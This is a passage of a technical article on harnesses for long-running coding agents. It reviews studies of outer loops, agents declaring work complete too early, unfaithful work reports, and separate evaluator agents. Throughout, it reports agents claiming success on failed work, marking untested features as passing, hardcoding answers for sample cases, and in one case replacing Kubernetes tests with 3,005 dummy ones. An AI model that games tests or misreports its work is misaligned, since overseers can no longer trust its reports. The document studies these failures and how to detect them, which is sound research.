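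A good goal also tells the agent what to do if it can't succeed. Otherwise, an agent with an impossible goal can only keep working or falsely claim success. OpenAI's main example asks Codex to bring a shop's checkout delay below 120 milliseconds for 95% of requests while keeping the correctness tests passing. Codex should continue if the delay has only fallen from 180 to 135 milliseconds, or if it is below 120 but a test fails. If the benchmark won't run or no reasonable approach remains, Codex should stop and report what it tried, what is blocking it and what it needs.

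### A loop around existing harnesses

Developers may no longer need to write their own loops now that the products have them built in. The Pragmatic Engineer's *what is loop engineering* quotes the engineer Max Kanat-Alexander as suggesting that looping was a temporary hack until harnesses could do the same from a single prompt. But *Harness-of-Harness* (Yan, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that an outer loop can still help, using one placed around three existing harnesses without changing them.

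Each iteration starts the same model and harness three times, in different roles. A planner reads the specification and the latest test report, then writes a plan with at most three priorities, a list of working behaviour to preserve and a way to check the result. A developer continues from the existing code and tests its changes along the way. A tester then examines a read-only copy of the software and records which requirements it can show are working. A requirement without enough evidence counts as a gap. In a sample report, a game's left and right controls work, but completing the objective produces no result screen. The next plan must preserve the controls and add the screen.

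Yan and colleagues wanted each plan to fix outstanding problems and add a small new capability, because an agent can otherwise spend iteration after iteration on repairs. The planner's published prompt gives repairs more weight than this suggests, ranking blockers and regressions (features that have stopped working) ahead of new features.

The run ends after a fixed number of iterations. Neither the developer nor the tester can end it early by declaring the software finished.

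Yan and colleagues tested the system on three benchmarks. In GameCraft-Bench, agents build playable games from written descriptions. FrontierSWE has harder engineering jobs, such as rewriting git in another programming language. In ProgramBench, agents get a compiled program and its documentation and must write code that behaves the same way. Each cell below gives the standalone harness's result, followed by the result after three iterations of Harness-of-Harness:

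| Harness and model | GameCraft-Bench (45 tasks, score out of 100) | FrontierSWE (15 tasks, average reward) | ProgramBench (hidden tests passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 49.6 → 71.5 | 0.31 → 0.54 | 60.4% → 66.5% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.9 → 49.0 | 0.23 → 0.31 | 45.3% → 57.6% |
| Pi with MiniMax-M3 | 42.2 → 58.8 | 0.26 → 0.55 | 35.8% → 52.7% |

The paper reports an average relative gain of 52.25%, the mean of nine gains ranging from 10% to 83%. For FrontierSWE, the average is based on how often each version beat the others in the experiment instead of the rewards above, but using the rewards would barely change it.

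### How much the loop adds

The comparison behind the 52.25% was not equal. The standalone agents made one pass at each task, while Harness-of-Harness made three and also had a planner and a tester. Yan and colleagues ran an equal-pass comparison for only one of the nine combinations, Codex on GameCraft-Bench. After each pass, they told the standalone agent to continue developing and testing the game:

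| Development passes | Standalone Codex | Harness-of-Harness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6 (2.6 million tokens per task) | 59.7 (2.9 million) |
| 2 | 55.0 (4.6 million) | 64.8 (5.7 million) |
| 3 | 58.2 (6.3 million) | 71.5 (8.4 million) |

With three passes each, the relative gain drops from 44% to 23%. That is still substantial, and Harness-of-Harness scored higher on all 45 games. Two of its iterations also beat three standalone passes while using fewer tokens, so extra tokens don't explain the gain. Yan and colleagues ran each condition only once per game, but 45 wins out of 45 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

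Much of the advantage appears before the first iteration ends. The first version of the game is already ten points ahead, and the tester's report can't have affected it because the tester runs after the developer. The lead must come from the planner's document and the developer's fuller instructions. Withholding the test reports from the planner lowered the score after three iterations from 71.5 to 65.2, still seven points above the standalone agent. Keeping the first plan throughout lowered it to 63.4, and rebuilding the game from scratch each time lowered it to 63.7.

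The standalone agent was told only to continue, with no updated plan. The paper doesn't test a Ralph loop that kept its specifications and `fix_plan.md` up to date. That would have been a stronger baseline and a more useful comparison for developers choosing between the two designs.

Codex also ran for ten iterations on FrontierSWE. Its win rate rose from 39% after the third iteration to 76% after the ninth, then fell to 73%. Each iteration was compared with the standalone version and the other iterations from the same experiment, so the win rates indicate that later versions tended to beat earlier ones but don't measure by how much. Over the first three iterations, most of the increase in reward came from three of the 15 tasks, and four tasks stayed at zero reward.

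The slip after the ninth iteration also shows that when a run stops on a budget, its last version may not be its best. Pi's results on ProgramBench slipped too, from 53.6% of the hidden tests passed after two iterations to 52.7% after three. A harness with git could return the earlier version, but it would need a reliable way to tell which was better.

### A game built over 70 iterations

For a longer trial, Yan and colleagues used Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol to build *Fusepoint*, a first-person shooter with a five-minute bomb-defusal mission. The agents started with an empty folder and a requirements document that specified two control points, a three-stage defusal, 18 enemies and separate endings for success and failure. They had tools for controlling the game engine and for finding or generating images and 3D models. Over several days and 70 iterations, people intervened only to restore network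 or API access.

In the first 27 iterations, the agents built the basic game and the number of open issues grew. They kept adding features until about iteration 49, then turned mainly to repairs, and the backlog began to shrink. By iteration 70, the tester had recorded 81 issues, with 65 closed and 16 still open. Seventeen had been reopened because a later change broke something that had worked.

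Yan and colleagues describe the result as a complete, playable game, but the only systematic assessment they report comes from the system's own tester, which ran on the same model as the developer. They released the game and videos of it, so others can judge it. Their supplement includes scoring instructions for a questionnaire for human players, but the paper gives no questionnaire results. It also has no version built by standalone Codex over the same period for comparison.

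The shrinking backlog is therefore hard to interpret, because it would also shrink if the tester got worse at finding new faults. The 17 reopened issues are some evidence against that explanation, since the tester could reopen them only by noticing that old features had broken.

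## Premature declarations of completion

Most harnesses rely at some point on an agent's own report of its work. The agent marks the feature as passing, writes the progress entry and, in Codex, closes the goal. Five studies from 2026 give some idea of how often these reports are wrong.

Suppose a session has two hours to add PDF export to the invented chat application. It could end in any of these ways:

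| What the agent does | Example | What the next session inherits |
|---|---|---|
| Stops early | It builds the export button and ends the session after 20 minutes, before any code creates a PDF | Unfinished work and unused time |
| Reports success wrongly | It writes "PDF export done", but no PDF exists | A false note that it may build on |
| Marks the task as passed without testing it | It reads through its code, finds it convincing and sets `passes` to true | A mark that may be right, but that nobody has checked |
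| Says openly that the work is unfinished | It writes "button works, no PDF yet" and leaves `passes` at false | An accurate starting point |

The first three are forms of premature completion, but the fourth isn't, although the feature may be just as incomplete. A session can also combine them, for example by stopping after 20 minutes and describing honestly what is missing. In a run with an outer loop, this does little harm, and less than a false report would, because the next session can read the note and carry on.

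### Failed work that agents reported as complete

In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) tested nine recent models on 69 long programming tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for Lua 5.1, then upgrades it one version at a time to 5.5. Each step starts from the code the agent left in the previous one, and in most tasks the agent is asked to keep a handover note, so a task resembles a run made of many sessions. The agent has two to four hours for each step and can see how much time remains. It often has some public tests to work with, but a step passes only if hidden tests show that it meets every requirement.

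Each model attempted each task four times. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of its steps but completed every step of a task in only 18.5% of its attempts. For 38 of the 69 tasks, no model completed every step in any attempt. Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. Some of that difference must arise because hard tasks and weak models produce consecutive failures. But most of the hidden tests also recheck earlier features, so a fault that the agent missed in one step can make it fail the next.

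To find out what agents said when they stopped, Zeng and colleagues sampled 2,157 steps. Claude Opus 5.5 read the agent's last messages in each and sorted them into four groups, without being told which model had written them or whether the step had passed. Failed steps ended like this:

| Final report on a failed step | Share |
|---|---|
| The step is complete, with no shortcoming named | 52% |
| A specific check fails or a feature is missing | 26% |
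| No final report | 19% |
| Time is the reason for stopping | 3% |

Agents gave the first kind of report, a clean report for short, on 73% of the steps they passed.

Failing agents seldom ran out of time. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. For six of the nine models, the median failed step used between 24% and 37% of its time and left 77 to 93 minutes unused. Even the agents that named a specific problem stopped with a median of 66 minutes left. When a model had mixed results on a step, its passing and failing attempts took about equally long. Zeng and colleagues conclude that agents stop when they judge the work to be complete. They can't say whether a longer time limit would help, because failing agents rarely used all the time they had.

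The 52% probably overstates how often agents said something false. About a fifth of the steps ask the agent to speed up part of a software library, and the agent passes only if its code is faster than a reference solution. In 88% of the speed-up steps that failed, the code gave correct results but wasn't fast enough. An agent could triple the speed, call the job complete, and still fail the step, even though its report may be accurate about what it did.

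### How much a clean report tells the next session

Suppose agents attempt 200 steps and pass half of them. At the rates that Zeng and colleagues measured, they will give a clean report on 73 of the 100 passed steps and 52 of the 100 failed ones. That makes 125 clean reports, of which 73 are right:

P(passed | clean report) = 73 / (73 + 52) ≈ 58%

Someone who knew nothing about a step would give it a 50% chance of having passed. A clean report should raise that to only 58%.

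The calculation works for other pass rates because a clean report always multiplies the odds of success by 0.73/0.52, or about 1.4. Agents passed 35% of the steps in the experiment. A clean report raises the chance of success to 43%, which matches the finding that 57% of steps with such a report had failed. Any other ending, including silence, lowers the chance to about 23%.

For comparison, a check that raised the chance of success from 50% to 90% would multiply the odds by nine. A test that passed every correct feature and rejected eight out of nine broken ones would do this. That is a modest standard for a test suite, but the agents' reports fell far short of it.

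The reports of some models deserve more trust than others:

| Model | Steps failed | Steps failed after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% |
| All nine models | 65% | 57% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% |

The two Claude models' reports mentioned unfinished work in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, and no other model's reports did so in more than 37%. Both models still stopped with time left instead of finishing that work. One of the two assigned these labels, which is a small reason for caution, although it didn't know which model had written each report.

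These figures don't apply directly to a list of 200 small features, because a step in this benchmark can involve tens of thousands of lines of code, whereas "New chat button creates a fresh conversation" takes a few minutes to build and test. Agents are presumably more reliable when they report that a small feature is finished, but a harness that accepts their reports without checking can't detect false ones for tasks of either size.

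### Passing the visible tests

In one task, the agent writes a program that works out where everything on a web page should go, including floats, which are boxes that sit at one side of the page while text flows around them. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a version that passed every public test but gave floats the wrong size. Only 2 of the public tests involved floats, compared with 22 of the hidden ones.

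Writing more tests would not necessarily have helped. An agent that wrongly believes a float should be as wide as the page will write that width into its test, and its faulty program will pass. According to Zeng and colleagues, the attempts that passed differed from those that failed mainly in what the agent compared its work with. On a task to build software for encrypted connections, Claude Opus 5.5 assembled an existing suite of conformance tests from packages on the machine and fixed the bugs it exposed. Gemini 4 Argon tested its version only against one existing program, OpenSSL, and failed. On another task, two agents made the same unrequested upgrade to a library, which changed how the application handled two web requests. One compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and undid the upgrade, while the other, GPT-6 Astra, left it in.

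Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, found a similar gap between visible and hidden tests. They had coding agents build new AI agents from a written description, add features to existing ones, or improve an agent's score on a benchmark. For the first two kinds of task, the coding agent could see two sample cases, and six hidden cases determined the score. Eleven of the 50 agents built from scratch scored at least 90 out of 100 on the sample cases by the end of development but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One of the eleven contained answers written specifically for the two samples.

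The researchers also compared 61 final reports with the coding agent's record of its work. Nine reports conflicted with the record, six from the building tasks and three from the benchmark tasks, and all nine claimed completion. None of the reports that admitted partial failure conflicted with the record, so it seems reasonable to believe an agent that says its work is unfinished, though the sample is small.

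Nine out of 61 is 15%, far below the 52% in Multi-step SWE, but the two figures measure different things. Wang and colleagues counted a report as unsupported only if the agent's own records contradicted it, while Zeng and colleagues compared reports with the results of hidden tests. An agent can truthfully record that it passed both sample cases and still be wrong about having finished, because its software hardly works. This seems to have been common, since the average score for agents built from scratch was only 11.2.

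Some of the new agents had the same fault as the agents that built them. Of the 33 attempts to add features that yielded any result, 13 produced an agent that reported outcomes inconsistent with its own logs. One of these agents, which was supposed to update a project's documentation after a code change, left four of its five required types of output empty in every hidden case but announced that its run was complete.

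The smallest model in the study, Qwen3.6, submitted nothing on any of the ten tasks that asked for new features. It typically wrote a plan and then ended the session.

### Why another benchmark found more timeouts

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents much bigger jobs, such as writing a C compiler or rewriting the Kubernetes server software in another programming language. They estimated that each of the 20 tasks would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours, and gave the agents two to ten hours. All 13 combinations of harness and model solved fewer than 30% of the tasks.

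For ten of the tasks, the researchers had GPT-5.5 read the failed attempts and identify the main cause. They left out crashes and unclear cases, which left 526:

| Main cause of failure | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The submitted code was wrong or incomplete | 219 | 41.6% |
| The agent ran out of time | 165 | 31.4% |
| The agent tried to cheat the tests | 81 | 15.4% |
| The agent stopped early | 40 | 7.6% |
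| The agent checked its work badly | 21 | 4.0% |

On these figures, stopping early looks rare and running out of time looks common, the reverse of what Zeng and colleagues found. Part of the contradiction arises because Desai and colleagues assigned each attempt only one cause, and faulty code took priority over stopping early. An agent that quit after an hour with half the compiler missing could therefore be counted under faulty code, whereas Zeng and colleagues would have counted it as an early stop.

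The difference in timeouts is probably real, because 31% is well above 12%. The most obvious explanation is that the agents in SWE-Marathon didn't know how much time they had. Desai and colleagues say this may have affected their pacing, since an agent with two hours should plan differently from one with ten. I doubt this explains the whole difference.

 

Agents in Multi-step SWE typically stopped more than an hour before the time limit, much earlier than necessary to avoid a timeout.

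The amount of work matters too. A SWE-Marathon agent had to do the whole job in one go, while Multi-step SWE divides a long project into steps. Its agents spent a median of 45 minutes on each step after the first. The harnesses also differed. Desai and colleagues used Terminus 2, a simple open-source harness, for seven of their 13 combinations, and it accounted for 63 of the 83 timeouts in one of their counts. Almost a third of its tool calls exactly repeated an earlier one. SWE-Marathon also tested older models. Neither study varied any of these conditions separately, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

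Wrong decisions about program structure were another common cause of failure, but Desai and colleagues describe this pattern for only three tasks. Faulty code caused 99 failed attempts at those tasks, and the researchers say that agents committed to a wrong structure and had no time to recover.

They also report that 524 of the 526 failed attempts showed some gap in the agent's own checking. The figure is not very informative, because in hindsight there is almost always some test the agent didn't run that would have caught the fault. The researchers call the measure nearly saturated, and it relies on a single model's judgement. Two of their examples are more informative. Claude Opus 4.7, extending a program that runs WebAssembly code, recorded 34,212 passes and no failures in its own test loop. The official tests included invalid programs that it should have rejected, but its loop had silently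 accepted them. In the compiler task, the same model saw that 778 of 780 visible tests passed and submitted the result as final despite the two failures.

The cheating attempts are the extreme form of marking work as passed without testing it. One agent decided that rebuilding Kubernetes honestly wasn't feasible, so it wrote code to empty the existing tests and add 3,005 dummy ones. The benchmark's safeguards caught this and all the other cheating that the researchers identified in submitted work. A home-made harness that only counts passing tests would have recorded a success.

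### False reports in everyday work

Benchmarks show how often agents fail hidden tests, but not what they tell the people they work for. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied real conversations in which a developer challenged something the agent had reported and the agent then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories:

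| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | "All changes are in place", although two of the page's controls still had the old text boxes |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reports 14 pending to-dos when the folder holds ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent says a tool prints no final message in a trial run, and the user produces a trial run with the message |
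| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent reports that a new fix is "deployed and healthy", but the health check was of an older version |

A few claims fit more than one category. In the largest category, 110 claims did not cover part of the required work, 71 described behaviour that failed under some condition, and 56 used an intermediate result, such as a successful build, as proof that a feature worked.

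In one case, a user wanted changes added to a pull request. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But it had pushed the branch to the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in a contributor's fork. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. After another failed attempt, the agent found the mistake and pushed the work to the right place. Everything it had said about its tests was true, so a harness that ran those tests would not have detected the mistake.

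The 69.3% figure covers only mistakes that users noticed and agents admitted. A feature that doesn't work is easier to notice than a wrong count, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of all false claims. In a separate random sample of 435 reports, Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim of any kind in 162 (37%).

Their challenged claims came from a larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), so the two studies don't provide independent evidence. Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what an agent had done. Of these episodes, 22.6% involved an agent inaccurately reporting its own work.

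That share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of such episodes fell, so false reports may not have become more frequent. The rise also isn't statistically significant within editor or command-line sessions taken separately. Command-line sessions have a higher share of inaccurate reports and became more common over the period, which could explain some of the increase.

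Most of these sessions had a person present. The median number of user messages was three per session in a code editor and five per session on the command line. The study could count a false report only if the developer objected to it. Among problems of any kind whose resolution appeared in the conversation, the agent corrected 91% after the developer objected and 3% without prompting. An agent working overnight gets no objections, so a false report that a developer would have caught within minutes can go straight into the progress file.

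### Why agents stop too soon

The best-supported explanation is that agents test against their own expectations. It accounts for the floats, the WebAssembly tests and the high scores on sample cases in AgentSWE. Wang and colleagues also ran a small experiment on two of their tasks, building each agent three times per condition. Providing two sample cases instead of none raised the average score by 34 points on one task and 29 on the other. In a separate comparison, telling the coding agent to write additional cases itself and run its work from start to finish raised the scores by about ten points and two points, which could be due to chance. The samples may have helped partly by showing the expected format, but the results fit the idea that an agent's own tests repeat its misunderstandings.

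Agents also explain away evidence that something is wrong. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's program returned "not a number" where the documentation required zero. The agent accepted the result because the code from the previous step did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. Qwen 3.8 Max reversed two parts of an email command to satisfy a test it had written, contradicting the standard in its folder. Zeng and colleagues say this happened in many failures but don't give a count.

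The agent often has the information it needs to correct its report. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report and the record of the work behind it, and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. Given only that question, it found 60% of them. With the researchers' categories as a guide, it found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The researchers had labelled the claims using the same records, so the test leaves out mistakes that the records don't reveal. Still, the results suggest that agents write many false reports because nothing makes them reread their own evidence.

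The third explanation is that agents learn in training that finishing is rewarded. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code and responses that sound complete, because honest reporting is harder to measure. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it, and Yang and colleagues call it a hypothesis. The large differences between models fit the idea, though they could equally come from differences in ability or in the harness. Testing it properly would require training two copies of a model and rewarding only one for accurate reports.

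Misjudgement can't explain every early stop. In 26% of failed steps in Multi-step SWE, the agent reported a specific problem and stopped anyway, usually with about an hour left. It may not have known how to fix the problem, or it may tend to end its turn once it has something to show. Context anxiety could produce the same behaviour, but none of the five studies tested for it.

Restarting the agent is a simple remedy for these honest early stops, provided the task list still shows the feature as failing. It helps much less when the agent has misread the specification, because the next session will probably see the feature marked as passing and move on. Catching this mistake requires a check that doesn't depend on the same agent's understanding, such as a conformance suite, the original application or a separate evaluator.

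## A separate agent that checks the work

In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness in which one agent builds an application and a second, called the evaluator, opens it in a browser and tries to use it. The evaluator can reject the work and send it back. Prithvi Rajasekaran, a member of Anthropic's Labs team, built the harness because applications from earlier designs often looked impressive but turned out to have bugs when somebody used them. His account also appeared in Japanese as *長時間アプリケーション開発のためのハーネス設計* (Rajasekaran, 2026).

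### Why agents praise their own work

When Rajasekaran asked agents to assess their own work, they praised it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where there is no test for whether a page looks generic, but agents also showed poor judgement on tasks with checkable results.

One possible reason is that models prefer their own output, though the evidence for this is mixed. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose between unlabelled solutions to short programming problems, one its own and one DeepSeek's. It picked its own 75% of the time, while Gemini and DeepSeek picked Claude's 63% and 64% of the time. Much of the difference came from a preference for documented code, which Claude also showed when neither solution was its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes much of the self-preference measured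 in earlier studies to judges that can't tell which answer is better. Some self-preference does seem to be real, though. According to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), it persists when judges grade against a detailed list of criteria, and it is strongest for work they identify as their own.

The conversation could also be to blame. After an hour on a feature, an agent has a context window full of its own reasons for thinking the feature works. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether a fresh session helps. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors:

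| Review | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| In a fresh session, with only the finished work | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| In the session that produced the work | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Second review in that same session | 22.7% | 21.0% |

Reviewing in a fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the old session, but not clearly better than a first review. Song originally claimed that it beat both, then withdrew the claim about the first review after excluding results that could not be verified. All of the reviews missed most of the errors, although the automatic matching may have failed to count some correct findings.

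A fresh conversation is therefore probably not enough. Rajasekaran argues for a separate evaluator on more practical grounds. He found it much easier to make a separate agent sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work, and the generator then had specific complaints to act on.

### Planner, generator and evaluator

The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. Anthropic's earlier two-part harness relied on the user to write a detailed one. Rajasekaran told the planner to be ambitious about scope but to leave out detailed technical decisions, because a wrong one would affect everything built on it. He also told it to look for places to add AI features. For a game-making program, the planner invented the name RetroForge and wrote requirements such as letting a user copy an existing project to start a new game.

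The generator builds the application in sprints, taking one feature at a time from the specification. It uses a fixed set of web tools and saves its work with git. At the end of each sprint, it reviews its own work, then hands it to the evaluator.

The evaluator controls a browser through a tool called Playwright and clicks through the running application as a user would. It also sends requests to the server and checks what the database contains. It then grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each criterion has a minimum score, and the sprint fails if any score falls below it, so good visual design can't make up for broken functionality.

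These criteria came from an earlier experiment with web page design, in which an evaluator graded pages over 5 to 15 rounds. Rajasekaran gave it sample pages with detailed scores so that its judgement would match his. The generator saw the criteria too, and its first drafts, made before any feedback, were noticeably better than pages made without the criteria. Some of the benefit of an evaluator may therefore come from writing down what counts as good. More rounds didn't always help, and Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one.

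The evaluator doesn't receive the generator's reasoning. Prabaker and Wilson say the team tried sharing it but preferred a structured handover, since the generator's mistaken confidence could bias the evaluator.

### From sprint contract to repair

A specification at this level of detail is hard to test. An evaluator can't tell from "Users can design levels" what to click or what should happen next. Before each sprint, the two agents therefore agree on a "sprint contract" that defines what counts as finished.

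The generator proposes what it will build and how to check it. The evaluator can object that the plan is too large, a test is too weak or an unusual case is missing. They exchange Markdown files until they agree, and the generator starts writing code only after that. In the game maker, the contract for sprint 3 had 27 criteria for the level editor alone.

The task list from Anthropic's earlier harness served a similar purpose, but one agent wrote it for the whole project on the first day. A contract comes just before the work it covers, and a second agent has to accept it.

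Suppose the generator has now built the level editor and reports that the sprint is ready. The evaluator selects the rectangle tool, drags it across the level and finds tiles only where the drag began and ended. The criterion says the tool should fill the whole area, so it fails. Rajasekaran published this finding and two others from the same build:

| Contract criterion | Fault | Cause the evaluator found | Repair this suggests |
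|---|---|---|---|
| Dragging fills a rectangle with tiles | Only the two end points get tiles | The code for filling an area exists, but releasing the mouse doesn't trigger it properly | Run that code when the user releases the mouse |
| A user can delete a point where a character appears | The Delete key has no effect | The code requires two kinds of selection, and clicking the point sets only one | Accept the one selection when the user is editing characters |
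| A request to the server can reorder animation frames | The server returns an error | The server tries to read the word "reorder" as a frame number | Check for "reorder" before looking for a number |

The generator receives these findings, repairs the code and submits it again. Rajasekaran says the findings were specific enough to act on without further investigation, but does not say how many attempts each sprint took. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the code with the frame-number fault had passed its unit tests, so a harness that relied on those tests would have accepted it.

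Prabaker also says the evaluator should report the defect and leave the generator to work out the cause. In these examples the evaluator also gave the cause, down to naming a line of code, which saves time when the diagnosis is right.

Agents don't always agree on a contract. *Multi-Paradigm Agent Interaction in Practice* (2026) tested contract negotiation on five requests. The agents agreed on three in the first round and on a fourth in the second, after the reviewer noticed that the plan left out making the charts. They still hadn't agreed on the fifth, a dashboard, after three rounds, so the system went ahead with the latest plan. An unattended run needs a limit like this because the agents could otherwise keep negotiating for hours.

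### One request, two game makers

To see what the harness added, Rajasekaran gave Claude Opus 4.5 the same one-sentence request twice, once as a single agent and once in the full harness. He asked for a 2D retro game maker with a level editor, an editor for sprites (the small images that make up a game), behaviours for characters and objects, and a mode for playing the game.

| Version | Time | Cost |
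|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20 minutes | $9 |
| Full harness | 6 hours | $200 |

The single agent's program looked reasonable when it opened, apart from some wasted space. But when Rajasekaran tried to play a game, his characters appeared on the screen but didn't respond to the keyboard. The code that defined them wasn't properly connected to the code that ran the game, and nothing on the screen indicated this.

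In the harness, the planner expanded the request into 16 features, including animation, sound, shareable links and an AI assistant for designing levels, spread over ten sprints. Rajasekaran could move his character and play the game, but the character overlapped a platform after landing on it, and a wall in an AI-generated level was too high to jump over. Like the cheaper version, the program had no explanation that users should create sprites and characters before filling a level.

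The harness cost 22 times as much and took 18 times as long. A game maker that can't run a game is close to worthless, so the extra $191 could still be good value. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator, because the planner, the contracts, the evaluator, a guide to visual design and the budget all changed together. Jarmak explains that a test of one component should remove it and hold everything else fixed. In the Harness-of-Harness experiment, much of the gain appeared before the tester's first report could have had any effect.

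The evaluator's logs are better evidence because they show it catching specific faults. But a single agent might also have caught the worst fault if prompted to play a game before finishing. A single agent with that prompt would have been cheap to run and would make a fairer comparison.

### What changed with Opus 4.6

Rajasekaran then tried to simplify the harness. He had already dropped context resets with Opus 4.5. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, he also removed the sprints because he expected that the stronger model could organise a long build without them. The evaluator now tested the whole application after the build, rather than grading each feature as the generator finished it, and could send the application back.

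He kept the planner because without it the generator started building straight away and produced an application with fewer features. He also kept the evaluator, although it now mattered less for some builds.

To test the new version, he asked for a "fully featured" music-production program that would run in a browser. The generator's first stretch of building lasted more than two hours:

| Phase | Time | Cost |
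|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| First check | 8.8 minutes | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 hour 2 minutes | $36.89 |
| Second check | 6.8 minutes | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 minutes | $5.88 |
| Third check | 9.6 minutes | $4.06 |
| Total | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 |

In the first check, the evaluator praised the design but found that several central features were only for show. Users couldn't drag clips of music along the timeline, and there were no instrument controls or visual editors for sound effects. The specification explicitly asked for these. In the second check, the evaluator found that the record button changed state when pressed but captured nothing from the microphone. Users also couldn't split clips or resize them by dragging an edge.

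The recording feature was a stub, much like the invented PDF export. Opus 4.6 could work coherently for two hours and still leave a feature as a stub.

The three checks cost $10.39, or 8% of the total, while the two builds that followed the evaluator's complaints cost $42.77. Most of the expense of having an evaluator is therefore the repair work it causes, which is worth paying for if the complaints are right.

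Rajasekaran made a short piece of music with the finished program's built-in agent, which set the tempo, wrote a melody and added drums. He describes the program as far from professional. Prabaker and Wilson report that listeners thought the music was poor. Claude can't hear, so the evaluator could confirm that the controls worked but not that the results sounded good.

A pilot experiment in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) shows how much it can matter when an evaluator can't observe the result. An agent repeatedly edited a website to attract more sign-ups, and a simulator it couldn't access calculated the result. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56% of them brought none. A stronger model then judged the changes from the files alone, with instructions to reject anything without good evidence. Of the changes it accepted, 44%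 reduced sign-ups. On a different task, where the files showed whether the agent had succeeded, the same judge accepted no false improvements. The users were simulated and the paper is a preliminary draft, but the contrast supports giving an evaluator a way to observe the result before trying to make it more capable.

### When an evaluator is worth its cost

Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth paying for when the task is beyond what the model can do reliably alone. For Opus 4.5, the game maker was close to that limit. Opus 4.6 could do more of the same work alone, so checking the easier parts became a waste of money, but the harder parts still benefited from an evaluator.

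As the generator becomes more reliable, a separate evaluator costs more for each fault it finds. Suppose, for example, that an application has 16 features and checking it costs $10. If the generator gets each feature right 80% of the time, a build will contain about three faults, and an evaluator that finds them all costs roughly $3 per fault. At 99% reliability, there is about one fault in every six builds, and the cost rises to more than $60 per fault. That might still be worthwhile for a payment system, but probably not for a hobby project.

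It is hard to tell where the limit lies, because agents' own reports are unreliable. A developer who wants to drop the evaluator should first run it on several builds to see whether it still finds anything worth fixing. The answer can differ between features in the same application, as when Opus 4.6 produced a working mixer but a fake record button.

Selective checking can also work at the level of individual steps. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), the model MiniMax M2.7 completed 75.5% of its coding tasks without any checks. When it verified its own work at every step, the cost more than tripled and the success rate was 75.3%. A small separate model that checked about 3% of the steps raised the success rate to 77.2% and the cost by 9%, though a gain that small may be partly due to chance.

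### Objections to the evaluator

The evaluator is also a language model, and Rajasekaran says Claude is a poor tester without special instructions. In early runs it found real problems, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially. He read its logs, found where he disagreed with its judgement and rewrote its prompt. After several rounds, he considered its grading reasonable.

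A developer can't just add a second agent and expect it to be strict. Prabaker and Wilson say the aim of tuning is to correct weaknesses that recur across projects, in which case much of it should be reusable. But their experiments centred on new web applications, and Wilson says the full design needs substantial testing and customisation before it suits an existing product.

Anthropic now offers a simpler version of the idea in its Managed Agents service. According to *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the user describes success in writing and a separate grader compares the work with that description. The grader has its own context window and, according to *Define outcomes*, explains which criteria passed and failed. Developers don't have to build the loop themselves, but someone still has to write good criteria.

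Even after tuning, the evaluator missed small layout faults and bugs in deeply nested features that it hadn't tested thoroughly. Rajasekaran argues that it was still a large improvement, because the game built by the single agent didn't work at all. That's fair, as long as nobody assumes an approved build is free of bugs.

The evidence is also thin. Rajasekaran published one direct comparison and judged both programs himself, after tuning the evaluator to agree with him. No outside user scored them, and the music program had no single-agent version to compare it with. The keyboard controls objectively didn't work, but one pair of runs can't show how often a single agent would make that mistake. Prabaker adds that the team's quality scores aren't very comparable across products or runs.

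### Controlled tests of separate evaluators

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, provide much better evidence, though on smaller tasks. They compared 17 ways of getting work checked, using seven coding models and selected tasks from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. In four of the designs, a separate critic started with an empty conversation, read the task and ran its own checks on the finished work. It could report faults but not repair them. These are the average changes in success rate, in percentage points, and the cost relative to running the same agent without the added checking:

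| Who checks, and when | Terminal-Bench | Cost | SWE-bench Verified | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, told at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03–1.08 times | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–0.94 times |
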